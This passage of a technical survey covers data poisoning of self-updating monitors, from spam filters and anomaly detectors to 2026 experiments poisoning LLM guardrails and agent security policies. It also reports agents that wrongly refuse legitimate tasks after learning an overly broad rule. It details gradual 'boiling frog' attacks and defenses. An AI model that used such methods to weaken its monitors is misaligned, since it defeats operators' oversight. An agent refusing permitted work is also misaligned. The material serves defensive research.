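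For example, in a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, a word that appears in 20 legitimate emails and two spam emails has a raw score of 0.09. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises its score to 0.83. A common word that appears in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises its score only to 0.23. The attack therefore affects less common words most, such as names and technical terms.

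With 101 attack emails, 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. In this version of the attack, the words came from Usenet, an old network of online discussion groups. The attack emails were very long, so the 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the data. When they made up 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

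The attack hardly changed how the filter classified spam. Even so, Nelson and colleagues expected it to help spammers, because users who keep losing legitimate mail will turn the filter off or search through their spam folders, and so see more spam.

An attacker can also target a single message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends spam containing a competitor's name and products to stop a customer from receiving the competitor's bid. Their test used only 20 target messages. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed 30% of the words in the target, the classification changed for 60% of the targets.

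#### Two early defenses

Nelson and colleagues tried two defenses. One, called Reject On Negative Impact, trains a small filter with each new email and another without it, compares their results on 50 stored messages, and discards the email if it makes the results too much worse. On average, each attack email with a broad word list reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between those numbers perfectly separated the attack emails from ordinary spam in a small preliminary test.

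This defense couldn't recognize the emails that targeted a single message. Those emails affect a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the stored mail may show no sign of the damage.

For the other defense, the researchers trained the filter on half of the mail and used the other half to reset both thresholds. They hoped the attack would raise the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so that new thresholds could still separate them. The filter stopped marking legitimate mail as spam. But when attack emails made up only 1% of the training mail, it classified almost all spam as "unsure".

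### False reports from organized groups

The attacker in the SpamBayes experiments could add only examples labeled as spam. Gmail users can also supply the opposite label, by reporting that a message in the spam folder is "not spam". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on Google's experience, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mark massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier this way. Bursztein doesn't say how much extra spam got through, so we can't tell from his report how well these attacks worked.

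He recommends, among other things, limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. This helps against a few very active accounts but less against many accounts that each report rarely. Honest users are easy to outvote because so few of them report anything. If a spam campaign reaches 200,000 people and one in 200 reports it, there are 1,000 honest reports. An attacker with 5,000 accounts can outvote them five to one while using each account only once.

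Limits still make an attack more expensive, since the attacker has to obtain all those accounts. Bursztein describes a busy black market in accounts and addresses and names the spread of such limits as a major reason for it. A system that acts on very few reports is much cheaper to attack. LiSA, for example, can put a broad rule into use after five matching reports.

People can also use false reports to harm legitimate users, a tactic Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking. He advises companies never to let reports trigger a penalty directly, but to first check whether they are genuine and look at other signals.

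On social platforms, political groups have organized this kind of reporting. In August 2020, Facebook suspended a network based in Pakistan that included 103 pages, 78 groups and 453 Facebook accounts. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty* found that the network had urged users to mass-report accounts critical of Islam and the Pakistani government. The network also used a browser extension to report accounts in bulk, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *The New Copyright Trolls*. The following year, Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had filed false reports against activists and other critics of the government (Meta, 2021).

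Such campaigns sometimes succeed. In December 2021, Twitter admitted that it had wrongly suspended accounts after receiving many malicious reports against journalists and researchers who study extremism. Techdirt's *Twitter Admits It Messed Up Suspending Accounts Under New Policy* (2021) describes how white nationalists used a new rule to report activists who photographed and filmed their rallies.

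These cases show that false reports can lead a platform to punish the wrong people, but not that a platform then retrained a classifier on the results. If one did, each wrongful suspension would become a training example, and restoring the account would not correct the classifier unless the label in the training data was also corrected.

### What theory adds

Experiments on one filter don't reveal what a cleverer attacker could do to a different one. Theorists have studied this question for online learners, which update after every example instead of once a week. A standard update rule is

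$$
\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t)
$$

θ<sub>t</sub> is the learner's current settings, x<sub>t</sub> is the new example, and y<sub>t</sub> is its label. The learner moves its settings a small step of size η in the direction that reduces its error ℓ on that example.

Each update starts from the result of the last one, so the timing of a planted example matters. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, found that attackers who chose which positions in the stream to corrupt did more damage than attackers who ignored the order or just flipped labels. Learners whose update steps shrink quickly were especially vulnerable, probably because a few early examples keep most of the influence. The paper recommends methods in which no version of the classifier depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging many recent versions.

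Their attacker knew the whole stream in advance. A real attacker doesn't, but may do almost as well. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studied an attacker who sees only past data and the learner's current state, and who plans each move after seeing the effect of the last. For data drawn from a finite set, the paper proved that the gap between this attack and the best possible one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples the attacker has seen. Four times as many observations halve the limit on the gap, so an attacker gains by watching the stream before acting.

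#### When standard defenses hold

Many defenses discard examples that look abnormal before the learner uses them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compared several of these filters, assuming the attacker knows exactly how they work. The simplest filter rejects any example whose numbers are too large overall. They proved that this limit is always weak, because an attacker can steer the learner toward any chosen settings, and getting ten times closer takes only a fixed number of extra planted examples.

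The strongest filter, known as the slab defense, uses the average example of each class, μ<sub>+</sub> and μ<sub>−</sub>. It accepts an example x with label y only if

$$
\left|(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^{\top}(x - \mu_y)\right| \le \tau
$$

This filter rejects an example that lies too far from the average of its own class, measured along the line that joins the averages of the two classes. In experiments, it could block attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

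The guarantee for the slab defense depends on calculating the two averages from a clean starting set that the attacker can't change. An operator who recalculated them from live traffic would lose that guarantee. A stricter filter doesn't solve the problem either, because it throws out too many clean examples and the learner improves more slowly. The lowest error rates mostly came from filters that kept 70% or 90% of the data.

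Wang and colleagues also proved that the same amount of poison can do little harm or a lot, depending on the task. In both of their examples, the learner has a size limit and the attacker may add one planted example for every ten clean ones. The easy task has only two possible inputs, 1 and −1, and the label is the sign. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples in this task. The hard task has 10,000 dimensions, and each clean example carries information about only one of them. In this task, the attacker has a more than 99% chance of being able to cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

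The difference comes from how quickly clean data repairs the damage. In the easy task, a single clean example contains everything the learner needs. In the hard task, a clean example corrects one setting out of 10,000, while a planted example can push all of them slightly in the wrong direction. Of the four real datasets Wang and colleagues tested, film reviews gave the highest error rates and a small medical dataset gave the lowest. Training data for language safety monitors probably resembles the film reviews more than the medical data, although its examples overlap far more than those in the hard task.

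#### A bound that holds against any reaction

Tests of particular attacks can't rule out a better one. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, therefore looked for a limit that holds against every attacker, including one who sees each update and reacts to it. They assume that each incoming example is a planted one with a fixed probability q, and that the attacker must choose planted examples from a bounded set A. If ℓ(θ) is the damage when the learner has settings θ, the long-run average damage can't exceed

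$$
\sup_{\theta,\; z \in A} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta) \Big\}
$$

Here z is the planted example, θ′ is the learner's state after the next update, and sup means the worst case over all states and all allowed planted examples. The function λ is a free choice, and a good choice gives a tighter bound. The bound holds because the changes in λ from one step to the next cancel out over a long run, leaving only the average damage.

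For example, suppose a simple monitor tracks the average score of harmless traffic, whose true value is μ, by moving its estimate θ a fraction η of the way toward each new score. Let the damage be θ − μ, the amount by which the estimate is too high, and let λ(θ) = θ/η. The expression in braces simplifies to q(z − μ). If a planted score can be at most R above the true average, the long-run error is at most qR. If 1% of scores are planted and R is three standard deviations, the estimate ends up at most 0.03 standard deviations too high on average, however the attacker reacts.

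A company can enforce the assumed limit on R by discarding extreme scores, but nothing keeps q at 1% if an attacker can open more accounts. At q = 50%, the bound in the same example is 1.5 standard deviations. The bound also covers only the long-run average, so individual periods can be worse. Bose and colleagues worked out usable bounds for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers but left deep learning to future work, so their method does not yet provide a bound for guardrails built on language models.

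### Guardrails that learn from incidents

Evidence on language-model guardrails comes mainly from experiments published in 2026. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that keeps a written memory of past attacks. Each entry describes when to block a kind of request and which similar but harmless requests to allow. When a new request arrives, software looks up related entries, a language model discards those that don't apply, and the guardrail reads the rest before it decides.

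Choi and colleagues then tested what happens when an attacker controls part of the feedback. In one test, the attacker labeled harmful requests as safe. With 20% of the feedback poisoned, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. In a separate test, the attacker labeled harmless requests as harmful, and false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. With 10% poisoned, neither rate changed.

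The percentages would fit a test set of 240 prompts. In that case, successful attacks rose by one prompt and false refusals by 11, which could be partly chance. At 20%, the attempt to let harmful requests through also had the unintended effect of raising false refusals from 5.0% to 9.2%.

The guardrail's design limited the damage. The lookup rarely found the poisoned entries, and the relevance check removed at least a third of those it did find. The guardrail also treats its memory as advice, so a false entry doesn't force it to accept a request it can recognize as harmful.

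False refusals rose to 32.1% when the attacker could write entries directly into the memory, although the share of successful attacks never rose above 2.5%. Choi and colleagues fixed this by giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight in the lookup. The guardrail then retrieved none of the injected entries, and false refusals returned to 10.8%. The lower weight probably also limits the influence of legitimate new entries until someone vets them. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows the guardrail's instructions.

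#### One incident and a rule that is too broad

A single incident did more damage to SED, a defense that learns from attacks on AI agents, which Noor and Jiang (2026) studied in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If it decides that the agent did, SED writes a security rule and applies it to later tasks.

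Noor and Jiang ran an agent in a simulated workplace chat, with ordinary tasks that included inviting people and adding them to channels. Before the poisoning, the agent completed 50 of 50 such tasks (five in each of ten runs). After one successful attack that involved channel membership, it completed 18 of 50. SED had learned to treat membership changes in general as suspicious, instead of only those the user hadn't asked for.

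SED still blocked the original attack in all 60 attempts, and the agent still completed every unrelated task. An operator who tested only security would have concluded that the defense had adapted correctly. Further incidents of the same kind didn't broaden the rule. After a period of ordinary use, the success rate recovered to between 60% and 65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

The attack works only if the agent falls for it, because otherwise SED has no harmful incident to learn from. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted the attacks that Noor and Jiang tried. Stronger agents therefore give their defenses fewer chances to learn a bad rule.

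#### Overly broad rules without an attacker

Guardrails can also become too strict when no attacker influences their feedback. SED's judge sometimes classified legitimate but sensitive actions, such as adding a colleague from the same organization, as harmful, and SED then wrote rules restricting them. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens.

Choi and colleagues did measure a similar effect. They ran their guardrail on 12 streams of requests, each containing a kind of attack that was new to it, and gave it honest feedback. False refusals rose on 11 of the 12. The largest rise was from 5.1% to 17.0%, while the share of successful attacks in that stream fell from 73.9% to 34.5%. That may be a good trade when half of the requests are attacks, as in this test. On a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, the same changes would mean about 12,000 more refusals of harmless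 requests for every 40 attacks stopped.

#### Checking how much a new rule would block

Noor and Jiang tested two remedies for rules that are too broad. The first, which they took from Choi and colleagues, gives SED both the attack and a similar but harmless case when it writes the rule. The second is a breadth check on each proposed rule before SED saves it. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the kind the rule covers, and the check estimates whether the rule would block them. It also checks whether the rule restricts an action regardless of who asked for it. If the rule is too broad, SED rewrites it up to twice, and the new version must still detect the original attack.

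The table shows the share of legitimate tasks that two agents completed. The poisoned Nemotron agent completed 52% here and 36% in the earlier experiment, because results varied between batches.

| | Agent using Nemotron | Agent using gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| Poisoned, with a harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| Poisoned, with the breadth check | 88% | 60% |

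Both remedies helped, and neither weakened the defense against the original attack. The more effective one varied by agent. The main advantage of the breadth check is that nobody has to find the harmless examples by hand.

The check left 15 of 25 proposed rules unchanged, narrowed nine and failed to narrow one. In some of the remaining refusals, the rule correctly allowed the user's request, but the agent refused it because it looked like the attack. An operator therefore needs to test both the wording of a rule and how the agent applies it.

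### Who can write to the loop, and what gets vetted

The share of poisoned data is a poor guide to the damage. Poisoning 1% of the emails disabled SpamBayes, poisoning 20% of the feedback barely affected the guardrail that Choi and colleagues built, and SED needed only one incident. These experiments measured different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the largest share did the least damage. The damage depends more on how much one planted item can change. A long email changes the scores of thousands of words at once, and a broad rule applies to every later request of its kind.

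The attacker's access also matters. Choi and colleagues kept the guardrail and the 20% share the same, and false refusals rose to 15.4% when the attacker could only give feedback and to 32.1% when the attacker could write to the memory. Some parts of a monitor are even more sensitive. When Shire and Kim contaminated 1% of the reference set that determined their thresholds, their probes missed nearly everything.

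So many of these attacks caused false alarms partly because of the labels that outsiders could supply. The attack emails entered SpamBayes only as spam, and SED writes rules only after incidents classified as harmful. Outsiders could therefore add examples labeled harmful to both systems, which learned to block too much. Spammers use Gmail's "not spam" button to label spam as harmless and try to cause misses. Operators can't assume that poisoned updates will only make a monitor block too much. Huang and colleagues found that poisoning about 1% of the training data in a Rapid Response pipeline could cause severe errors in either direction.

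Confirming that a reported attack is real does not ensure that the rule drawn from it is sound. Noor and Jiang planted false evidence of harmful actions in ten cases, and SED's judge rejected it every time. Four other direct attempts to corrupt the defense also failed. The damaging incident got through because the judge correctly recognized it as a real attack, and nobody had checked whether the resulting rule was too broad. Human confirmation of each new threat, as at Sangfor, would have the same gap if reviewers checked only whether the attack was real.

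Testing an update's effects can catch problems that checking its facts misses, if the tests cover the right cases. Nelson and colleagues tested how each new email affected the filtering of a random sample of old mail, which exposed broad attacks but not those aimed at one future message. The breadth check uses test cases written around the new rule, where the rule is most likely to do harm. Both methods test one update at a time, so an attacker can still poison a monitor through a series of updates that are each small enough to pass.

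## Gradual loss of sensitivity through many small changes

A monitor that learns from recent traffic what counts as normal has to accept some change, because legitimate traffic changes too. An attacker can exploit this through gradual poisoning. The attacker sends something slightly unusual, the monitor accepts it and updates, and the next item can be slightly more unusual. Researchers often call this a "boiling frog" attack, after the folk tale of a frog that stays in a pot of slowly warming water.

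### How small steps add up

Suppose a monitor reduces each event to one number. It keeps a running mean, c, and raises an alarm if a new number x is more than a distance r from that mean. After accepting x, it moves the mean a small part of the way toward it:

$$
c' = c + \frac{x - c}{n}
$$

The effect is the same as replacing a number equal to the mean with x in a set of n numbers. An accepted number is always within r of the mean, so one event can move the mean by at most r/n.

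Suppose the mean starts at 0, with r = 3 and n = 1,000, and the attacker wants the monitor to accept a 6. A 6 sent at the start would raise an alarm. The attacker instead sends a 3, which is just within the limit and moves the mean to 0.003. The attacker can then send 3.003, and continue in the same way. After 1,000 such events, each accepted by the monitor and each moving the mean by only 0.003, the mean is 3 and the monitor accepts the 6.

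The test fails because each planted number shifts the mean from which the next one is measured. A monitor that measured from the original mean would have rejected the second planted number. But it would also reject legitimate traffic that had changed, and the mean was updated to follow such changes.

### How much traffic an attacker needs

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far this kind of attack can go. Their detector represents each event as a list of numbers, keeps a running mean of these lists (the centroid), and raises an alarm if a new event lies too far from it. They assume that the attacker knows the detector and its training data, and can add events but not alter existing ones. Under these assumptions, the best attack places each new event at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the event the attacker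 ultimately wants accepted.

They measure progress by the displacement D, which is how far the centroid has moved in that direction, in units of r. In the example above, the attacker needed D = 1. If the attacker controls all the new traffic, the effort depends on what the detector does with old data. For i planted events and n original ones,

$$
D \le \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)\ \text{if it keeps everything}, \qquad D = \frac{i}{n}\ \text{if it holds the number at } n
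$$

Nelson and Joseph had already found the exponential growth in effort for a detector that keeps everything. The set of data grows with every event, so each new event counts for less. With 1,000 original events, the attacker needs at least this many planted ones:

| Displacement needed | Detector keeps all data | Detector discards old data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
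| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Keeping all past data protects strongly only against attacks that look very different from normal traffic. It also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

The choice of which old data to discard matters less than one might hope. Kloft and Laskov considered a rule that replaces the stored event most similar to the new one, and expected it to offer some protection because it keeps the stored data varied. In simulations, the attack still advanced at a steady rate, and when the data had many dimensions, it advanced faster than against the simple running mean.

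#### A limit on the attacker's share

Real traffic also contains harmless events, and these pull the centroid back. Suppose a share ν of the events is planted. Each planted event pushes the centroid forward by 1/n, in units of r, while each harmless one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the displacement never exceeds

$$
\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}
$$

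An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centroid by at most about 0.053 of the radius, however long the attack lasts. With 50%, the limit is one radius, and with 90% it is nine. If the detector measured every event from the original centroid, the limits would be 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9. A fixed reference point therefore makes little difference unless the attacker controls a large share of the traffic.

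This bound assumes that harmless traffic keeps its original average and that the detector goes on accepting all of it. The second assumption can fail as the centroid moves, because some harmless events end up outside the accepted region. They then raise false alarms and stop pulling the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that if the false-positive rate rises above a limit α, the operator reloads a safe earlier version and pauses the updates. The bound on the average displacement becomes

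$$
\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}
$$

If an attacker controls 5% of the traffic, limiting false positives to 0.5% gives a bound of 0.058, hardly worse than before. Limiting them to 20% gives a bound of 0.32, so a stricter limit protects much better.

The false-positive rule works because moving the centroid in one direction makes harmless events on the opposite side trigger false alarms. Many safety monitors flag only scores above a threshold T. If planted traffic slowly raises T, harmless requests still pass and false alarms become rarer, so the rule would never take effect. The limit on the attacker's share would still help, because low-scoring harmless traffic would keep lowering T.

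#### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 harmless web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks of 20 types. Most attacks were only slightly outside the accepted region, and displacements between 0.058 and 0.179 were enough to hide them. At such short distances, keeping all the old data would hardly have slowed the attacker (first row of the table).

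The theory predicts that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. The researchers used a simulation to check the prediction for one attack on Microsoft's web server, where the predicted share was 15.2%. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

On the imagined service with 100,000 requests a day, 5.5% would be 5,500 requests. Kloft and Laskov think that such volumes would be very expensive on a highly visible website, but they don't think a limit on traffic is enough by itself. If the monitor keeps a separate average for a small category of traffic, such as requests in a rare language, an attacker may also find that category easier to dominate.

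### Slow poisoning in computer networks

The clearest comparison of sudden and gradual poisoning comes from detectors that watch traffic between the main nodes of a large network. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 such nodes. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. It treated four traffic patterns as normal and raised an alarm when the part of a measurement they didn't explain was too large.

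The attacker in this study wants to send a flood of traffic from one node to another without raising an alarm. For a week beforehand, the attacker adds junk traffic along the same route, mostly when the route is already busy. Traffic on the route then varies so much that the retrained detector classifies this variation as one of the normal patterns. The flood resembles that pattern when it arrives.

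The detector missed 4% of the floods before any poisoning. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the volume gradually, by 5% a week for three weeks, the detector missed half of the floods.

Part of the difference arises because the gradual attacker ends up adding more traffic than the sudden one. Three increases of 5% leave the route with about 16% more traffic than at the start. But the 2009 abstract *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that gradual attacks need significantly less junk traffic and take only moderately longer.

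Weekly retraining can gradually make a detector less sensitive. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes a detector that is retrained each week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything that raised an alarm. A large burst of junk traffic might therefore never reach the training data, but smaller amounts do, and the detector trained on them allows slightly more the following week.

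*ANTIDOTE* counters this by measuring variation in a way that extreme values can't dominate. Ordinary principal component analysis uses the variance, which averages squared distances from the mean, so a measurement ten times as far from the mean counts a hundred times as much. The new detector uses the median of the distances from the median, so moving the most extreme value further out changes nothing. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on this detector, whereas moderate amounts of it brought the original close to random guessing. Without poisoning, the two performed about equally well.

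Removing outliers doesn't stop an attacker whose data never look like outliers. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) showed this in systems that estimate how long messages take to travel between computers, such as the one used by the file-sharing program Vuze. These systems give each computer a position on an imaginary map, where the distance between two positions stands for the delay. Earlier researchers had found that computers sending false reports could distort the map, and they had added filters to reject reports that looked abnormal. The frog-boiling attack got past these filters and did more damage than the older attacks the filters were designed to stop. Chan-Tin and colleagues concluded that filtering outliers can't secure these systems by itself.

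### Two studies of a water plant

Industrial plants also use detectors that retrain on recent data, since pumps age and sensors shift. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied autoencoders, neural networks that compress sensor readings and then reconstruct them. Readings that follow the usual patterns come out almost unchanged, while a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

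The data came from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers had built for security tests. The attacker controls a sensor and wants, for example, to report a low water level while the tank is full, so that the tank overflows. The attacker knows everything about the detector, which retrains only on readings that raised no alarm. To poison the detector successfully, the attacker has to make it accept the false readings without making it flag normal ones.

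Kravchik and Shabtai tried ten attacks taken from the plant's records and could not hide any of them at full strength. They got four past the detector by weakening them. Giving the detector two more related sensors prevented the poisoning in three of these cases. The fourth attack needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold, and lowering the threshold stopped it.

They suggest two reasons for the resistance. The readings obey physical laws, so a false water level has to be consistent with the flow into the tank and the state of the pumps. The network was also small, and the attacker couldn't change its weights enough to make it accept the attack without making it worse at reconstructing normal readings. Most of the attacks also involved values far outside the normal range, such as a water level of 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1.0.

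A follow-up study, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), largely reversed this result. It simulated seven of the ten attacks on the same plant. Its simpler method starts from normal readings and moves them halfway to the attack. If that raises an alarm, the method uses a smaller step. Otherwise it adds the readings to the training data, retrains the detector and continues from there. When the detector processed two time steps at once, this method hid all seven attacks, and most needed no more than three planted sequences. When it processed 10, 20 or 30 steps, six of the seven still succeeded.

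Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the change. The first study used the recorded values, many of them extreme. The researchers in the second study had no record of what the sensors would have shown without the attacks, so they applied similar changes to normal data. This may have kept the false readings closer to what the detector had already learned. Extra sensors can't fully explain the earlier resistance, because two of the attacks now succeeded against the same four sensors that had blocked them before.

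The second study also tested defenses. Lowering the threshold forced the attacker to take smaller steps, just as a smaller r would in the running-mean example, and made some attacks impossible. Using longer sequences also helped, but reduced the detector's F1 score by 2% to 4%. A third defense combined two detectors, one for short sequences and one for long ones, and raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. On artificial data, the attacker needed eight planted sequences to get past the first detector and five to get past the second, but 62 to get past both together.

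Such detectors are still vulnerable to a patient attacker. On artificial data, Kravchik and colleagues found that with unlimited time they could teach the detector to accept any attack that its output range allowed. They expect practical limits to matter more, because operators have time to notice a long attack and changes in the plant can undo the poisoning. A real plant also reacts to false readings. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) added a simulated chemical process that responds to what its sensors report, and concluded that such systems are harder to poison than fixed recordings.

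For language-model guardrails, no physical law links one user's request to the next, so an attacker can change the wording gradually without contradicting a second sensor. The lesson about paired detectors may apply better here, if the two guardrails work differently enough.

#### What newer experiments add

The gradual attacks described so far date from 2008 to 2022, and none targeted a language-model guardrail. The 2026 guardrail experiments in the previous section used either a fixed share of false feedback or a few incidents, so they don't show what a slow attack over many updates would do.

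*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) comes closer, although it covers only one round of retraining. The study paired a malware classifier with a second model that looks for files unlike the training data. In most of its tests, people inspected the 500 most unusual files. The attacker planted harmless files containing a hidden pattern, then added the same pattern to malware. To succeed, the malware had to pass the classifier and stay out of those 500.

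More planted files sometimes made the attack less successful. The second model had to tell the planted files apart, and there was too little room for them near the typical harmless file, so it moved files with the hidden pattern further away, where they looked unusual. As in the water-plant study, an attacker had more trouble satisfying two different models than one. Slow poisoning might still work, since an attacker with several rounds could adjust to both.

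### When reviewers' standards shift

A monitor can also lose sensitivity without an attacker, because the people who label its alarms gradually change what they count as harmful. Research on human judgment gives one reason to expect them to count more as harmful over time and another to expect them to count less.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end. For some participants, that share later fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect or paid them to be consistent. Similar changes appeared when people looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals.

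If reviewers behave the same way, they will label more borderline requests as harmful when clear cases become rare. A monitor retrained on those labels will raise more alarms. The researchers also found that people narrowed the category when examples became more common. During a wave of attacks, reviewers might therefore label requests as harmless that they would have marked as harmful in a quiet month.

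Reviewers see only the requests the monitor flags, so their idea of harm would shift with the monitor's precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) rather than with the share of harmful requests in all traffic. In the June example from the section on missing feedback, harmful requests became twice as common in the reviewers' queue while the detection rate fell by almost half. If reviewers responded as participants did in the dots experiment, their idea of harm would narrow while the monitor was missing more harmful requests.

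Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond to alarms more slowly or less often when most of them are false. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) describes a study that used video to observe 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in the intensive care unit and 99% on the ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these nonactionable alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Fatigue could explain this, but so could workload, since a nurse with many alarms may be busier.

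The study measured response times rather than judgments. For a safety monitor, the corresponding risk is that tired reviewers dismiss true alarms without reading them properly. Each dismissed alarm can then enter the training data as a harmless example, and the retrained monitor will catch less.

In the imagined service, reviewers read 999 false alarms and 80 true ones a day. If they stretch the category enough to call one in 100 false alarms harmful, they add about ten wrong labels. They would have to dismiss one in eight true alarms through fatigue to add as many in the other direction. Equal numbers of wrong labels can still have unequal effects, because ten is a much larger share of the 80 harmful examples than of the harmless ones. Stretching the category can also increase fatigue, because it leads to more alarms, including false ones.

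Neither study tested trained reviewers applying a written policy, so the size of these effects on a real monitor is uncertain. An operator can measure them by mixing old cases with agreed labels into the reviewers' queue. If the policy hasn't changed but reviewers begin to judge those cases differently, their standards have shifted.

### Comparing with a fixed early version

A slow decline is hard to see from one week to the next, whatever its cause. Suppose the threshold T on the imagined service rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week, with the same bell-curve scores as before. Detection starts at 80%:

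| Week | Detection rate | Change from the week before | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | −0.6 points | −0.6 points |
| 10 | 73.9% | −0.6 points | −6.1 points |
| 25 | 63.4% | −0.7 points | −16.6 points |
| 50 | 43.7% | −0.8 points | −36.3 points |

An operator who investigates only weekly drops of more than one point would never investigate. Meanwhile, false alarms would fall from 999 a day to about 44, which would look like progress. If the operator instead compared each week's version with the first week's, the drop would exceed one point in the second week, and within a few months it would be too large to mistake for chance. Losses can add up in this way even when each update has passed a test, as they could under Sangfor's rule for its guardrail.

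The comparison needs unchanged copies of the early scorer, its threshold and a set of cases with known labels. The cases alone would reveal a fall in detection of known attacks. With the old monitor as well, the operator can run both versions on current traffic and examine the requests that only the old one flags. These requests are a small part of traffic, and they contain whatever the monitor has learned to ignore. An operator would also reload the saved version under Kloft and Laskov's rule.

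Comparing a monitor with its early version shows what has changed, but not whether the change was a mistake. The early version falls behind new attacks, as the frozen jailbreak detector did within months. Some of the requests that only it flags will be false alarms that later updates rightly removed, so someone has to read a sample of these requests to tell which are real attacks. Attacks that both versions miss don't appear in the comparison. The operator also needs a record of each decision to tell whether a threshold crept upward or managers raised it on purpose.

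## Thresholds changed by crises and complaints

Managers sometimes change a threshold in response to a crisis or user complaints. At Meta and Anthropic, people rather than software made the changes described here. Their decisions are still useful evidence about self-adjusting monitors, because an automatic rule that reacted to incidents and complaints would expose the monitor's threshold to the same pressures.

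### Meta's lower thresholds in October 2023

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, normally hid a comment as hateful only when its software was at least 80% certain that it broke the rules. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and a colleague reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) that managers made the filters stricter. When hateful comments kept coming, especially from the Palestinian territories, Meta tightened the filters further, but only there. Employees objected in an internal forum for Muslim staff.

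US Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the article's figures in a letter to Meta that December. Meta first cut the threshold T from 80% to 40% in part of the Middle East, then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. According to the Middle East Institute, the 40% threshold applied in Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the occupied Palestinian territory. Meta's managers lowered T as hateful comments became more common, whereas an alarm budget would have raised it.

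If the scores are true probabilities, each threshold implies a judgment about which mistake is worse. Let c<sub>F</sub> be the harm done by hiding a harmless comment and c<sub>M</sub> the harm done by leaving a hateful one up. For a comment with probability p of breaking the rules, hiding it does less harm on average if p·c<sub>M</sub> is larger than (1 − p)·c<sub>F</sub>. The break-even point is

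$$
T = \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}
$$

A threshold of 80% makes sense if wrongly hiding one comment is as bad as missing four hateful ones, and a threshold of 25% makes sense if missing one hateful comment is as bad as wrongly hiding three. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% therefore gives a missed hateful comment 12 times as much weight relative to a wrongly hidden one.

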